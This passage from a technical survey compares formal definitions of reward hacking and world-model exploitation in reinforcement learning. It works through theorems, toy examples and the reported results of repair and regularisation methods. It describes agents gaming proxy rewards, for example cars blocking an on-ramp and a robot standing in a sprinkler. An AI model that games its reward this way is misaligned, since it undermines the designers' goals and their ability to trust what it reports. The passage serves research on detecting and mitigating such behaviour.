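Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". Two reward functions are hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference in true return is tiny and training is unlikely to reach both policies. For example, suppose the true reward is function C, [[0, 4], [0, 1]], and the proxy differs only in giving 1.001 instead of 1 for staying in state 1. The proxy is hackable, although switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can lower the true return by less than 0.0015, out of a range of 4.

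"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" presents the definition's symmetry as its main problem. The definition treats behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return the same as the reverse, although an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to discover complex behaviour of the first kind. A robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward function would undervalue doing so. Simple behaviour of this kind is more worrying because it can appear early in training and lead designers to trust the proxy, and the true return may then fall later.

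Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, want a definition to separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. Under the strict definition, both the 1.001 proxy and −C are hackable. They also want a threshold for true return below which an agent counts as hacking, since a proxy that leads to mediocre behaviour hasn't necessarily been hacked.

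### What the strictness buys

Unhackability guarantees that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return, whatever the optimiser, and no weaker condition does so. If the two returns rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, some search could move from the policy with the lower proxy return to the one with the higher, and the true return would fall. Ruling that out requires knowing something about the search.

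The label "hackable" is a poor predictor of what training will do. The alternatives below try to make it more informative, and each either accepts some loss of true return or assumes something about which policies matter.

### Tolerating small losses

Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring a reversal unless the true returns of the two policies differ by more than some tolerance ε. With R₁ as the true reward and R₂ as the proxy, the pair is then hackable if the policy set contains π and π' such that

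J₂(π) < J₂(π') and J₁(π) − J₁(π') > ε

The 1.001 proxy passes this test if ε is at least 0.0015. The proxy [[0, 4], [0, 0]], which omits the reward for staying in state 1, passes only if ε is at least 1.5, the largest loss found earlier for this pair. Under the tolerant definition, then, a proxy passes if its worst-case regret is within a chosen limit. A STARC distance bounds the same regret without needing a limit set in advance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a similar tolerance for errors in the model of the environment.

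The definition covers every pair of policies, including the first and last in a training run. So if a run ends with a higher proxy return than it started with, its true return can end at most ε lower, however long the run. But ε has to be in units of true return, and a pair of policies that no learner would ever reach can still determine whether a proxy satisfies the definition.

### Counting only the policies that training meets

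Another suggestion by Skalse and colleagues is to count reversals in proportion to how likely training is to encounter them. They describe the idea only in words. One way to write it is as the probability that a change of policy lowers the true return, given that it raises the proxy return:

P( J₁(π) > J₁(π') | J₂(π) < J₂(π') )

Here π is the earlier policy and π' the later one, drawn from some distribution over what training does. This removes the symmetry, because a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return counts only if training is likely to start at or pass through it.

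The probability depends heavily on the distribution of π and π'. If the change in visit counts from π to π' is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, the probability is the angle between the two projections divided by 180 degrees. For C and the proxy that omits the reward for staying, this is 22/180, or about 12 percent. (For the 1.001 proxy it is about 0.01 percent.) But if π and π' come from the steepest-ascent run that starts at the uniformly random policy, the probability is 0, because the true return rises throughout that run.

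Nobody knows the right distribution before training. A probability also doesn't measure the size of the loss, so a designer who cares about both likelihood and size could average the loss over the same distribution.

### Comparing only two policies

A much simpler restriction keeps the strict definition and shrinks the policy set to two. One is π̂, an optimal policy under the proxy. The other is a reference policy π_ref, such as the system already in use. Since nothing has a higher proxy return than π̂, only one reversal is possible, and the pair is hackable if

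J₂(π_ref) < J₂(π̂) and J₁(π_ref) > J₁(π̂)

Proxy C omits the reward for staying. Starting from a uniformly random reference policy, the proxy return rises from 2 to 4 and the true return rises from 2.5 to 4, so the proxy and true reward are unhackable on these two policies.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this version to state what their method achieves. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a proxy that a person has written and learns a correction g, which it adds to the proxy. It repeats three steps:

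1. Train a policy on the repaired reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and ask a person which of two runs is better.
3. Fit g to all the answers collected so far.

The answers alone don't determine g. If the proxy ranks two runs in the wrong order, one can raise the return of the better run or lower that of the worse one. PBRR therefore minimises

error in predicting the answers + λ₁ · mean of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean of g(better run)²

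where g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along the run τ. The first mean covers the pairs of runs that the original proxy ranks correctly, and the second covers those it ranks wrongly. Both terms discourage changes to runs that need none, so the correction mostly lowers the return of bad runs. In the boat race it would make circling worth less instead of making finishing worth more. This suits proxies that are too generous, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think covers most known examples of reward hacking. For proxies that err in other ways, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the rounds go on.

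Their guarantee applies to any round in which the optimal policy under the repaired reward is the same as in the previous round. That policy's true return is then at least as high as the reference policy's, so the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on these two policies. The theorem assumes that people compare every pair of runs the two policies can produce, make no mistakes, and judge runs by regret, which is the discounted sum of how far each action falls short of the best available one. The repaired reward must also agree with every comparison they make.

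The policy that is optimal under the repaired reward has no regret under that reward, so the repaired reward ranks its runs at least as high as any run of the reference policy. The policy hasn't changed since the last round, so people have already compared all these runs, and the repaired reward matches their comparisons. The policy's runs therefore have no more true regret than the reference policy's runs. The result follows because a policy's average true regret is the gap between its true return and the optimum.

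This guarantee is modest because it doesn't specify when the policy will stop changing, it doesn't cover any third policy, and the reference policy may be a poor one. A variant of PBRR that explores more widely has a different guarantee, which is that its total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T if the return of a run is linear in known features.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments where the proxy leads to hacking:

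- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed, and the trained cars block a motorway on-ramp so that the other traffic can keep moving.
- In pandemic control, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules even when few people are infected.
- In glucose control, the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot has to water tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes them all look watered.

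After two rounds, PBRR had a much higher true return than every other method in three of the four environments. In the fourth, traffic control, it matched a method that learns a reward function from scratch. It beat the reference policy in all four, and it still performed well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. Longer training on the repaired reward did not reduce the true return in the traffic and pandemic environments, but it eventually did in glucose control. A repaired reward can therefore pass the test on two policies and still fail under further optimisation.

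These results used three random seeds and simulated answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the guarantee covers the version they tested, but this seems too generous, because the theorem requires error-free answers based on regret. They sampled the answers from a model in which the run with the higher true return is more likely, but not certain, to be chosen.

### Correlation under a base policy

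Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the proxy's optimum with a reference policy, which they call the base policy, but they first require the proxy to be reasonable. They argue that designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed looks like a good measure of traffic flow. It stops being a good measure when cars block the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

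To make this precise, draw state-action pairs in proportion to the base policy's visit counts. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average true and proxy rewards of these pairs, and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The correlation is

r = E[ (R₁(s,a) − m₁) · (R₂(s,a) − m₂) ] / (σ₁ · σ₂)

R₂ counts as a correlated proxy if r is positive. Such a proxy is hackable if some policy optimal under R₂ has a lower true return than the base policy. −C is not a correlated proxy for C, so it is not a hackable proxy for C.

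In the two-state world, the uniformly random policy visits all four state-action pairs equally often. The true rewards under C are 0, 4, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 2.6875. The proxy rewards are 0, 4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 3. The covariance is 2.75, which gives

r = 2.75 / √(2.6875 · 3) ≈ 0.97

The proxy's only optimal policy is π10, which raises the true return from 2.5 to 4. This is not hacking under the correlation-based definition, although the pair is hackable in the strict sense.

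Whether a pair is hackable can depend on the choice of base policy. In the last section, training on the proxy [[0, 2], [0, 0]] with the true reward [[0, 2], [0, 1]] took the true return from 1.5 up to 2.125 and then down to 2. If the base policy is uniformly random, the correlation is 0.87 and the pair is not hackable, because training ends above 1.5. If the base policy is instead the one at the peak, the correlation is 0.92 and the pair is hackable. This dependence makes sense if the base policy is what the designer would otherwise use. But it means that a fall in true return doesn't count as hacking if the return stays above the base policy's.

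### A lower bound on the true improvement

The correlation also limits how misleading the proxy can be for policies that behave much like the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues multiply all returns and visit counts by 1 − γ, so that each policy's counts add up to 1 and form a probability distribution μ. They measure the difference between two such distributions by the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ(s,a) − μ_base(s,a))² / μ_base(s,a)

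This becomes large when a policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. For any policy π that never takes an action in a state where the base policy never takes it, they prove that

(J₁(π) − J₁(π_base)) / σ₁ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J₂(π) − J₂(π_base)) / σ₂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The improvement in true reward is at least the improvement in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, all measured in standard deviations. A higher correlation between the two rewards makes the penalty smaller.

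To see why, we can shift and scale both reward functions so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². This remainder is the part of the proxy that can rise without the true reward rising. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the base policy to π can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy improvement beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

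For C and the proxy that omits the reward for staying, switching from the uniformly random policy to π10 gives χ² = 1. The proxy gains 0.58 standard deviations and the penalty is 0.25, so the true reward must gain at least 0.34. Undoing the scaling means that true return must improve by at least 1.1, and it actually improves by 1.5.

The theorem suggests training on the proxy return minus λ · √χ², with λ = σ₂ · √(1 − r²). The base policy's gain on this objective is zero, so a policy that maximises it can't have a lower true return than the base policy, though it might not have a higher one. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one environment where some policy improves both returns but the lower bound never rises above zero, and another where maximising the bound leads to the true optimum.

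Computing λ requires the correlation, which depends on the true reward. For a proxy learned from data, they show that the correlation is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. A hand-written proxy has no such bound, so its designer must estimate the correlation another way.

### Why the penalty uses visit counts

Developers who train language models on human preferences already penalise departures from a base policy, but they measure those departures by comparing action probabilities. In longer tasks, this measure can miss large differences in outcomes. For example, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time keeps its action probabilities close to those of the base policy, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

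Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a very broad family of measures on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, the agent moves from a good state to a bad one with probability 1 − γ at each step and can't go back. The proxy reverses the rewards of these two states, but it is right about two other states, which keeps the correlation positive. If γ is 0.99, doubling the probability of leaving the good state raises it from only 1 percent to 2 percent, but raises the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states from a half to two thirds. When γ is close enough to 1, the penalty is always smaller than the gain in proxy return.

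The two kinds of penalty are equivalent in the usual training of chatbots, because developers treat a whole answer as one action and the model does not influence the next prompt. They differ when a model acts over many steps in an environment that responds to it.

Using χ² instead of the more common KL divergence also matters, because KL grows only slowly as an action becomes more likely than it was under the base policy, while χ² grows exponentially in the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Models trained with a KL penalty can therefore still drift into nonsensical text.

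### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the same four environments and on a language model. In three of the environments, the base policies imitated a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and an existing insulin controller. In the grid world, the base policy was trained on the true reward and took 10 percent random actions. For the language model, they used a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. Visit counts are hard to compute in large environments, so they trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and used it to estimate the ratio of their visit counts.

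In all five environments, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone reduced the true return to far below the base policy's. The table gives median true returns over five random seeds, with those for traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL, action probabilities | χ², visit counts | True reward |
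|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In the glucose task, the penalty on visit counts recovered most of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it recovered little, though it did better than the penalty on action probabilities, which barely moved the agent from the base policy. For the language model, only the choice between KL and χ² makes a difference. The median returns are close, but the KL penalty was less reliable. A separate model rated the trained model's answers better than the base model's 12 to 54 percent of the time with KL, depending on the seed, and 52 to 54 percent of the time with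 χ².

These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true return in each case. A designer without the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way, and a wrong choice can make the result much worse. In traffic control, a χ² penalty on visit counts gave −54.35 at a quarter of its best strength, almost as bad as no penalty.

Staying close to the base policy also helps only if the base policy is good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used weaker reference policies, and PBRR outperformed the best of the penalties for straying from them. A person can still use a bad reference policy to see what is wrong with the behaviour the proxy ranks highest.

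### Comparing rewards state by state

Some definitions look only at the rewards and ignore how they rank policies. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, says that reward hacking occurs when, for some state and action,

R₂(s,a) ≫ R₁(s,a)

so that the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward there. The definition sets no threshold for "greatly". It also disagrees with the policy ordering in simple cases. Adding 100 to every reward in C creates a large overestimate everywhere and leaves the ranking unchanged. The function −C reverses every preference, but it never exceeds C, since none of C's rewards is negative. By this definition the first proxy is hacked and the second is not. The proxy [[0, 4], [0, 0]] never exceeds C either, so it passes.

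Singha uses the definition to motivate a method that gives less weight to rewards where value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. The method assumes that the proxy's errors are large only where this uncertainty is high. In experiments with simulated annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents. But the method can't detect a mistake through disagreement if all the raters make it, for example if they all think that hitting targets is a good sign in a boat race.

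Laidlaw and colleagues describe an older condition from research on robust decision-making, which limits the error in both directions:

|R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a)| ≤ c for every state and action

When proxy return rises, this limits the loss in true return to 2c/(1 − γ), the bound derived earlier. For C and the proxy that omits the reward for staying, c is 1 and the bound is 4, which is the entire range of true returns. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in realistic cases the error can be arbitrarily large in some states, such as when a car waits on the on-ramp forever.

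Potential shaping causes problems for all definitions that compare individual rewards, including the correlation-based one. The reward functions [[0, 0], [8, 4]] and [[0, 4], [0, 0]] differ only by shaping, so they rank all policies the same way. But their correlation under the uniformly random policy is −0.52, so neither counts as a proxy for the other.

The first step of a STARC distance removes shaping, which would solve this problem and make the correlation of these two functions 1. The lower bound on the true improvement still holds, because the step changes every policy's return by the same amount. For C and [[0, 4], [0, 0]], the correlation under the uniformly random policy falls from 0.97 to 0.93, which equals the cosine of the angle between their projections.

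The table compares the definitions by applying each one to the true reward [[0, 4], [0, 1]] and the proxy [[0, 4], [0, 0]], with a uniformly random reference policy.

| Definition | What one needs to know | What passing guarantees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | how both functions rank all policies in the set | a rise in proxy return never lowers the true return | hackable |
| tolerance ε | the same, plus the size of each true loss | a rise in proxy return costs at most ε | hackable if ε is below 1.5 |
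| weighted by probability | both rankings, and which policies training will meet | reversals are rare, if the assumed distribution is right | 12 percent or 0, depending on the distribution |
| two policies | both returns of the reference policy and the proxy's optimum | that optimum is no worse than the reference policy, unless the proxy ties them | unhackable |
| correlation | rewards under the base policy, and the true returns of the base policy and the proxy's optima | the proxy's optima are no worse than the base policy | not hackable, r = 0.97 |
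| overestimate in some state | both rewards for every state and action | nothing about returns | no hacking |
| error of at most c | the largest error in any state | a rise in proxy return costs at most 2c/(1 − γ) | c = 1, loss of at most 4 |

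## Does the same problem arise when the model of the world is wrong?

So far, the two reward functions have shared one environment. In practice, an agent often trains in a world model, a program that predicts the result of each action. Even if the reward function is perfect, errors in these predictions can make a worse policy look better. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that a policy trained this way may adapt to flaws in the model, a failure that researchers often call model exploitation.

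*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, defines this failure by comparing rankings, as Skalse and colleagues did for reward hacking. The reward function, start distribution and discount factor stay fixed, and two transition functions take the place of the two reward functions. The transition functions are exploitable if the policy set contains policies π and π' such that

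J₁(π) > J₁(π') and J₂(π) < J₂(π')

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the first and second transition function. "Equivalent" and "trivial" keep their meanings, now applied to transition functions.

Suppose the reward in the two-state world is function C, [[0, 4], [0, 1]], and the world model has one mistake. It predicts that an agent trying to stay in state 1 slips back to state 0 with probability 0.4, but in reality the agent never slips.

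| Policy | True return | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | 0 | 0 |
| π01 | 1 | 0.71 |
| π10 | 4 | 4 |
| π11 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

An agent trained in this model would choose π11 because slipping appears to increase its reward. In the model, the agent gets 1 for trying to stay, and when it slips, it can get 4 for moving to state 1 again. In reality, it stays in state 1 and gets 1 per step, so it does worse than with π10.

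On the four deterministic policies, the two transition functions are exploitable only if the predicted chance of slipping is above 1/4. With stochastic policies, any positive chance is enough. If the chance is 0.01, for example, π01 returns 1 in reality and 0.990 in the model. Policies that always leave state 1 are unaffected by the mistaken prediction, so each has the same return in both. Their returns cover every value from 0 to 4, so one of them returns 0.995, which is worse than π01 in reality but better in the model.

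Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that, on any policy set that contains an open set, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent transition functions is exploitable. As with reward functions, this holds even if one considers only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

### Why the earlier proof doesn't carry over

The proof by Skalse and colleagues compares two reward functions over a single set of visit counts. But when the model's transition function differs from the real one, each policy has two sets of counts, one in reality and one in the model. For π11, they are (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) in reality and (0, 0.75, 0, 1.25) in the model with a slip of 0.4.

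The return is also nonlinear in the transition probabilities. Raising the chance of slipping from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.9 to the return of π11, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.6. Since probabilities can't be negative, a transition function has no counterpart to −R, the reward function that reverses every preference.

The argument that mixes the best policy with the worst does carry over if policies may depend on the whole history, as Skalse and colleagues allow. If an agent tosses a coin once to choose between two policies, its return is the weighted average of theirs under any transition function. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to prove their result for non-stationary policies, but their proof has a gap. They let such a policy depend only on the time step, so its actions can't depend on the toss. A time-dependent policy can reproduce the mixture under one transition function, but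 may need different action probabilities to do so under another.

### A proof from gradients

The new proof for stationary policies works directly with action probabilities. As before, p and q are the probabilities of action 1 in states 0 and 1. With a slip of 0.4 in the model, the two returns are

true: (12p + q − 6pq) / (2 + p − q)

model: (12p + q − 2.8pq) / (2 + p − 0.6q)

In every finite environment, returns are rational functions of the action probabilities because the state values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients are linear in those probabilities. Rational functions are smooth where they are defined, so each return has a gradient, the list of its rates of change with respect to each probability.

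At the policy that chooses every action with probability 0.5, the true gradient is (3.25, 0.25) and the model's is (3.62, 0.54). Both returns rise with p and with q, but q has a larger effect relative to p in the model. Increasing p slightly and decreasing q by more can therefore raise the true return while lowering the model's. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.4) raises the true return from 2.50 to 2.51 and lowers the model's from 2.64 to 2.62.

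The same works in general if the two gradients point in different directions anywhere in the open set. If they point in exactly opposite directions, following one of them is enough. The only way to avoid a reversal is for the gradients to point the same way throughout the open set, and the hard part of the proof is to show that the two rankings then agree everywhere:

1. A rational function's behaviour on a small open region determines it everywhere. If the gradients are parallel on the region, they are parallel at every policy that gives all actions positive probability.
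2. Neither gradient is ever zero at such a policy, so they can't switch from pointing the same way to pointing in opposite ways.
3. Any two of these policies with the same return under the first transition function are joined by a path along which that return stays constant. The path runs at right angles to the first gradient and so to the second as well, which means that the second return is also constant along it. Policies that tie under one function therefore tie under the other.
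4. The second return is thus a function of the first, and it must be an increasing one because the gradients point the same way. By continuity, this extends to policies that give some actions probability zero.

The path in the third step exists because, under a single transition function, visit counts form a convex set and the return is linear in them. The visit counts of policies with equal returns therefore form a flat, connected slice of that set.

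The argument still works if the two returns come from different reward functions in one environment instead of different transition functions, so the theorem also proves the 2022 result. Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that they use only the fact that returns are rational functions. That claim is slightly too strong, because the third step also needs returns to be linear in visit counts, but they are in both cases.

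### Is a wrong model just a wrong reward?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of exploitation gives rise to a case of hacking. If two transition functions are exploitable under a reward R, there is another reward R' such that R and R' are hackable in the true environment. To construct R', take the two policies that the transition functions rank in opposite orders, and subtract the true visit counts of the better one from those of the worse one. For π10 and π11, this gives

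R' = [[0, −0.5], [−1, 1.5]]

Under R', π11 returns 2 and π10 returns −1.5, while C ranks π10 higher.

This link is weaker than it sounds, because the construction uses the wrong model only to pick out two policies, and any two that R ranks differently would work. Setting R' = −R would also work.

In general, no Markov reward function ranks all policies in the true environment in the same order as the wrong model does. In the model with a slip of 0.4, two policies each return 0.5. The first never leaves state 0 and tries to stay in state 1 with probability 10/13. The second leaves state 0 with probability 2/23 and always leaves state 1. A third policy, whose visit counts in the true environment are the average of theirs, leaves state 0 with probability 1/21 and tries to stay in state 1 with probability 5/11. Any Markov reward that gives the first two policies equal returns in the true environment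 must give the third the same return, but in the model the third returns 0.54.

Hacking also does not always imply exploitation. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for action 0 in any state, and another gives 1 for action 1. They rank π00, which always takes action 0, and π11, which always takes action 1, in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But because each policy collects the same rewards wherever its actions lead, no error in the transition function can change how either reward function ranks the two policies.

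### Finite sets of policies

For reward functions, the corrected Theorem 2 guarantees an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent, as long as the policies' visit counts don't lie on one line. Transition functions have no such guarantee. Such a partner obviously can't exist when the discount factor is 0, because only the first step counts and all transition functions are equivalent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a less obvious case.

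Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the reward is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Consider only the policies π01, π10 and π00, with a discount of 0.5. Whatever the transition function, π01 earns 1 at every step and returns 2, while π10 earns nothing. π00 earns 1 whenever it is in state 0. It starts in each state half the time, so its return is between 0.5 and 1.5. The ranking is therefore π10 < π00 < π01 under every transition function, so all transition functions are equivalent here.

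The paper introduces this result by saying that model exploitation persists even in finite policy sets, but the example instead shows that it is not always possible to get a different ranking without reversing a strict preference. No two transition functions in the example are exploitable, and even a very bad world model ranks all three policies correctly.

The result depends on which policies are in the set. In the two-state world, π11 ties with π00 under this reward. If we add π11 to the set, a model with a slightly wrong prediction for staying in state 0 breaks the tie without reversing the order of any two policies, so the model is unexploitable but not equivalent to the true one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which tasks and finite policy sets allow such a model. They doubt there is a simple answer, and suggest starting with deterministic policies in particular kinds of environment.

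### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

To separate small disagreements from large ones, the paper introduces a tolerance. Two transition functions are ε-exploitable if some two policies satisfy

J₁(π) − J₁(π') > ε and J₂(π') − J₂(π) > ε

Each policy in the pair must have an expected return more than ε higher than the other's under one of the two transition functions. In the example with a slip of 0.4, π10's expected return is 0.5 higher than π11's in reality but 0.25 lower in the model, so this pair counts only if ε is below 0.25.

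Whether large reversals are possible depends on the error in the model and on how far ahead the agent looks. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two predictions for any state and action, meaning the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for a discount of 0.9. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the transition functions are not ε-exploitable on any policy set as long as the effective horizon is at most

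H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

This is the safe horizon. With an error of δ = 0.01:

| Tolerance ε | Safe horizon | Discount factor | ε as a share of the highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.73 | 3% |

A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives slightly shorter horizons, 10 and 3.2. Under this rule, reducing the model's error to a quarter only doubles the horizon.

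The theorem rests on a bound on how much one policy's return can differ between two transition functions, a result known as the simulation lemma. The original version, with rewards known exactly, gives γδ/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this treats a share δ of the probability as newly misplaced at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They instead track how much of the two predictions still overlaps. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, and this gives the bound

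B = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the old bound is 99 out of a maximum return of 100, and the new bound is about 50. Under either bound, a one percent error could be very harmful at that horizon.

The safe horizon is the horizon at which B equals ε. To see why, suppose two policies are ε-exploitable. Adding the two inequalities gives a total of more than 2ε. Rearranging the terms shows that this total is also the sum of two differences, one per policy. Each is the difference between that policy's returns under the two transition functions, which is at most B. The total is therefore at most 2B, so B must be greater than ε.

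No better formula in terms of ε and δ is possible. Suppose state 0 gives a reward of 1 per step, and state 1 gives no reward and can't be left. In reality, action 0 is safe and action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.01, but the model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe action returns 11 and the risky one returns 10, so action 0 is better by exactly 1 in reality, while action 1 is better by exactly 1 under the model.

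Within the safe horizon, no policy's return differs by more than ε between the model and reality. Switching to a policy that looks better in the model can therefore lower the real return by at most 2ε. Lobel and Parr derive the same factor of two for an agent that finds the best policy in a wrong model.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that the theorem is consistent with a 2015 finding by Jiang and colleagues that agents should plan less far ahead when data are scarce. But a shorter horizon also changes the objective. Under function C, any discount factor below 1/3 ranks π11 above π10, even with a perfect model. Shortening the horizon to stay safe may therefore favor the wrong policy both in the model and in reality.

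### How loose is the bound?

The paper compares the bounds with actual gaps in four small examples, each with three states and a discount of 0.9. The actual gap is the largest ε for which the pair is ε-exploitable.

| Relation between the transition functions | Error δ | Actual gap | Bound B | Bound from the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one is trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 | 40 |
| equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
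| exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

No return can exceed 10 here, so the simpler rule gives no information in any of the four cases. B is also well above every actual gap, and the pair with the largest error has a much smaller gap than the last pair.

The comparison makes the bounds look looser than they are, because the actual gaps cover only policies with the same action probabilities in every state, while the bounds cover all policies. The second pair isn't equivalent on all policies. Its second transition function follows the first 70 percent of the time and jumps to a uniformly random state the other 30 percent. With the reward and start distribution used here, it ranks policies exactly as the first function would with a discount of 0.63 instead of 0.9. The two discounts give different relative weights to changes in different states, so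 some stationary policies are ranked in opposite orders and the pair is exploitable.

Part of the looseness is real, because δ measures the worst error anywhere, even where it doesn't matter. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) illustrates this with a two-step task. In one version, the model is as wrong as possible about a transition that doesn't affect reward, and every policy keeps its exact value. In another, the first action succeeds with probability 0.50 and the second with 0.49, but the model gives the second 0.51. That small error makes the agent choose the wrong action. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety.

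### Evidence from learned models

There seems to be no published reply that disputes or extends the theorems. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preferences to repair model exploitation, cites the paper. The most relevant measurements come from *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), which trained ten existing policies for each of two simulated robots for another 500 steps against a fixed learned model. The model and the environment ranked the old and new policies in opposite orders in 30 percent of cases for one robot and 20 percent for the other.

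On average, the true return fell by 22 for one robot and 29 for the other, while the return in the model fell by 5 and 17. This differs from the usual account, in which the agent raises its score in the model while real performance falls. Here, the model mostly underestimated how bad the new policies were. Audits of size 2 or 4 detected none of the reversals, and audits of size 8 detected two thirds of them for one robot and none for the other.

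In one case, the true return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while the return in the model rose from 371.6 to 372.9. This is a reversal under the strict definition, but it no longer counts with a tolerance of 1.3 or more, because the return in the model rose by only 1.3. The true return still fell by 178.8. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call for finer measures and suggest adapting the correlation used by Laidlaw and colleagues. Applying the tolerance only to the true return, as the tolerant definition of hackability does, would also help a designer worried about real losses.

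## What do the rankings reveal about reward functions in use?

The theorems compare a proxy with a true reward function, but designers rarely have a true reward function written down. They start from a task, such as having a robot wash the dishes, and write or learn a reward function for it. Skalse and colleagues argue that this is risky even if the reward function describes the task perfectly, because people care about more than clean dishes, and their broader values also imply a ranking of the robot's policies. If some reward function expresses those values, the task's reward function is a proxy for it, and the pair is hackable unless both rank all policies in the same order. Reward functions would therefore have to encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and Skalse and colleagues suspect that encoding them may be intractable.

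They reach a similar conclusion about reward functions learned from human judgements, which they consider almost certainly hackable and so unsafe to optimise. They recommend using such a reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from any of this, because their definition is very strict.

### Does a narrow reward do harm?

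Suppose the task in the two-state world is to move from state 0 to state 1, which is worth m each time. People also value each step of staying in state 1 at k, which the task reward omits. The task reward and the full reward, which includes k, are hackable for every positive k. An agent that perfectly optimises the task reward follows π10. Under the full reward, π10 and π11 tie when k is a third of m, and π10 is the best policy for any smaller k. The designer therefore only needs to know that k is below that limit. This requires far less than encoding broad values, though a real task reward leaves out many things, and few of them come with a limit like this.

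So the theorem alone doesn't show that a hackable proxy is unsafe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and in four of the nine settings that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tried, optimising the proxy led to no hacking. But the absence of hacking so far is weak evidence that further training will be safe. Skalse and colleagues point to plots from these and earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses, while the proxy keeps rising.

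A proxy can also fail by ranking two policies equally when one is better. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes two trained robots in a small gridworld that both reached a proxy reward of 23, although one had delivered no dirt to the bin and the other had delivered two loads.

Skalse and colleagues suggest alternatives that include imitating human behaviour and constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward subject to limits on other quantities. A constraint shrinks the policy set, but the remaining set usually still has volume, so the theorem still applies. When m = 2 and k = 1, optimising the task reward leads to π10, which has a true return of 2. If the designer also requires F(1,1), the discounted number of times the agent stays in state 1, to be at least 0.75, the best permitted policy under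 the task reward has a true return of 2.25. The task reward and the true reward still rank many pairs of permitted policies in opposite orders. The constraint helps because it rules out the policies where the omitted reward is lowest, but the designer had to know what the task reward omitted to write it.

### Is there a true reward function at all?

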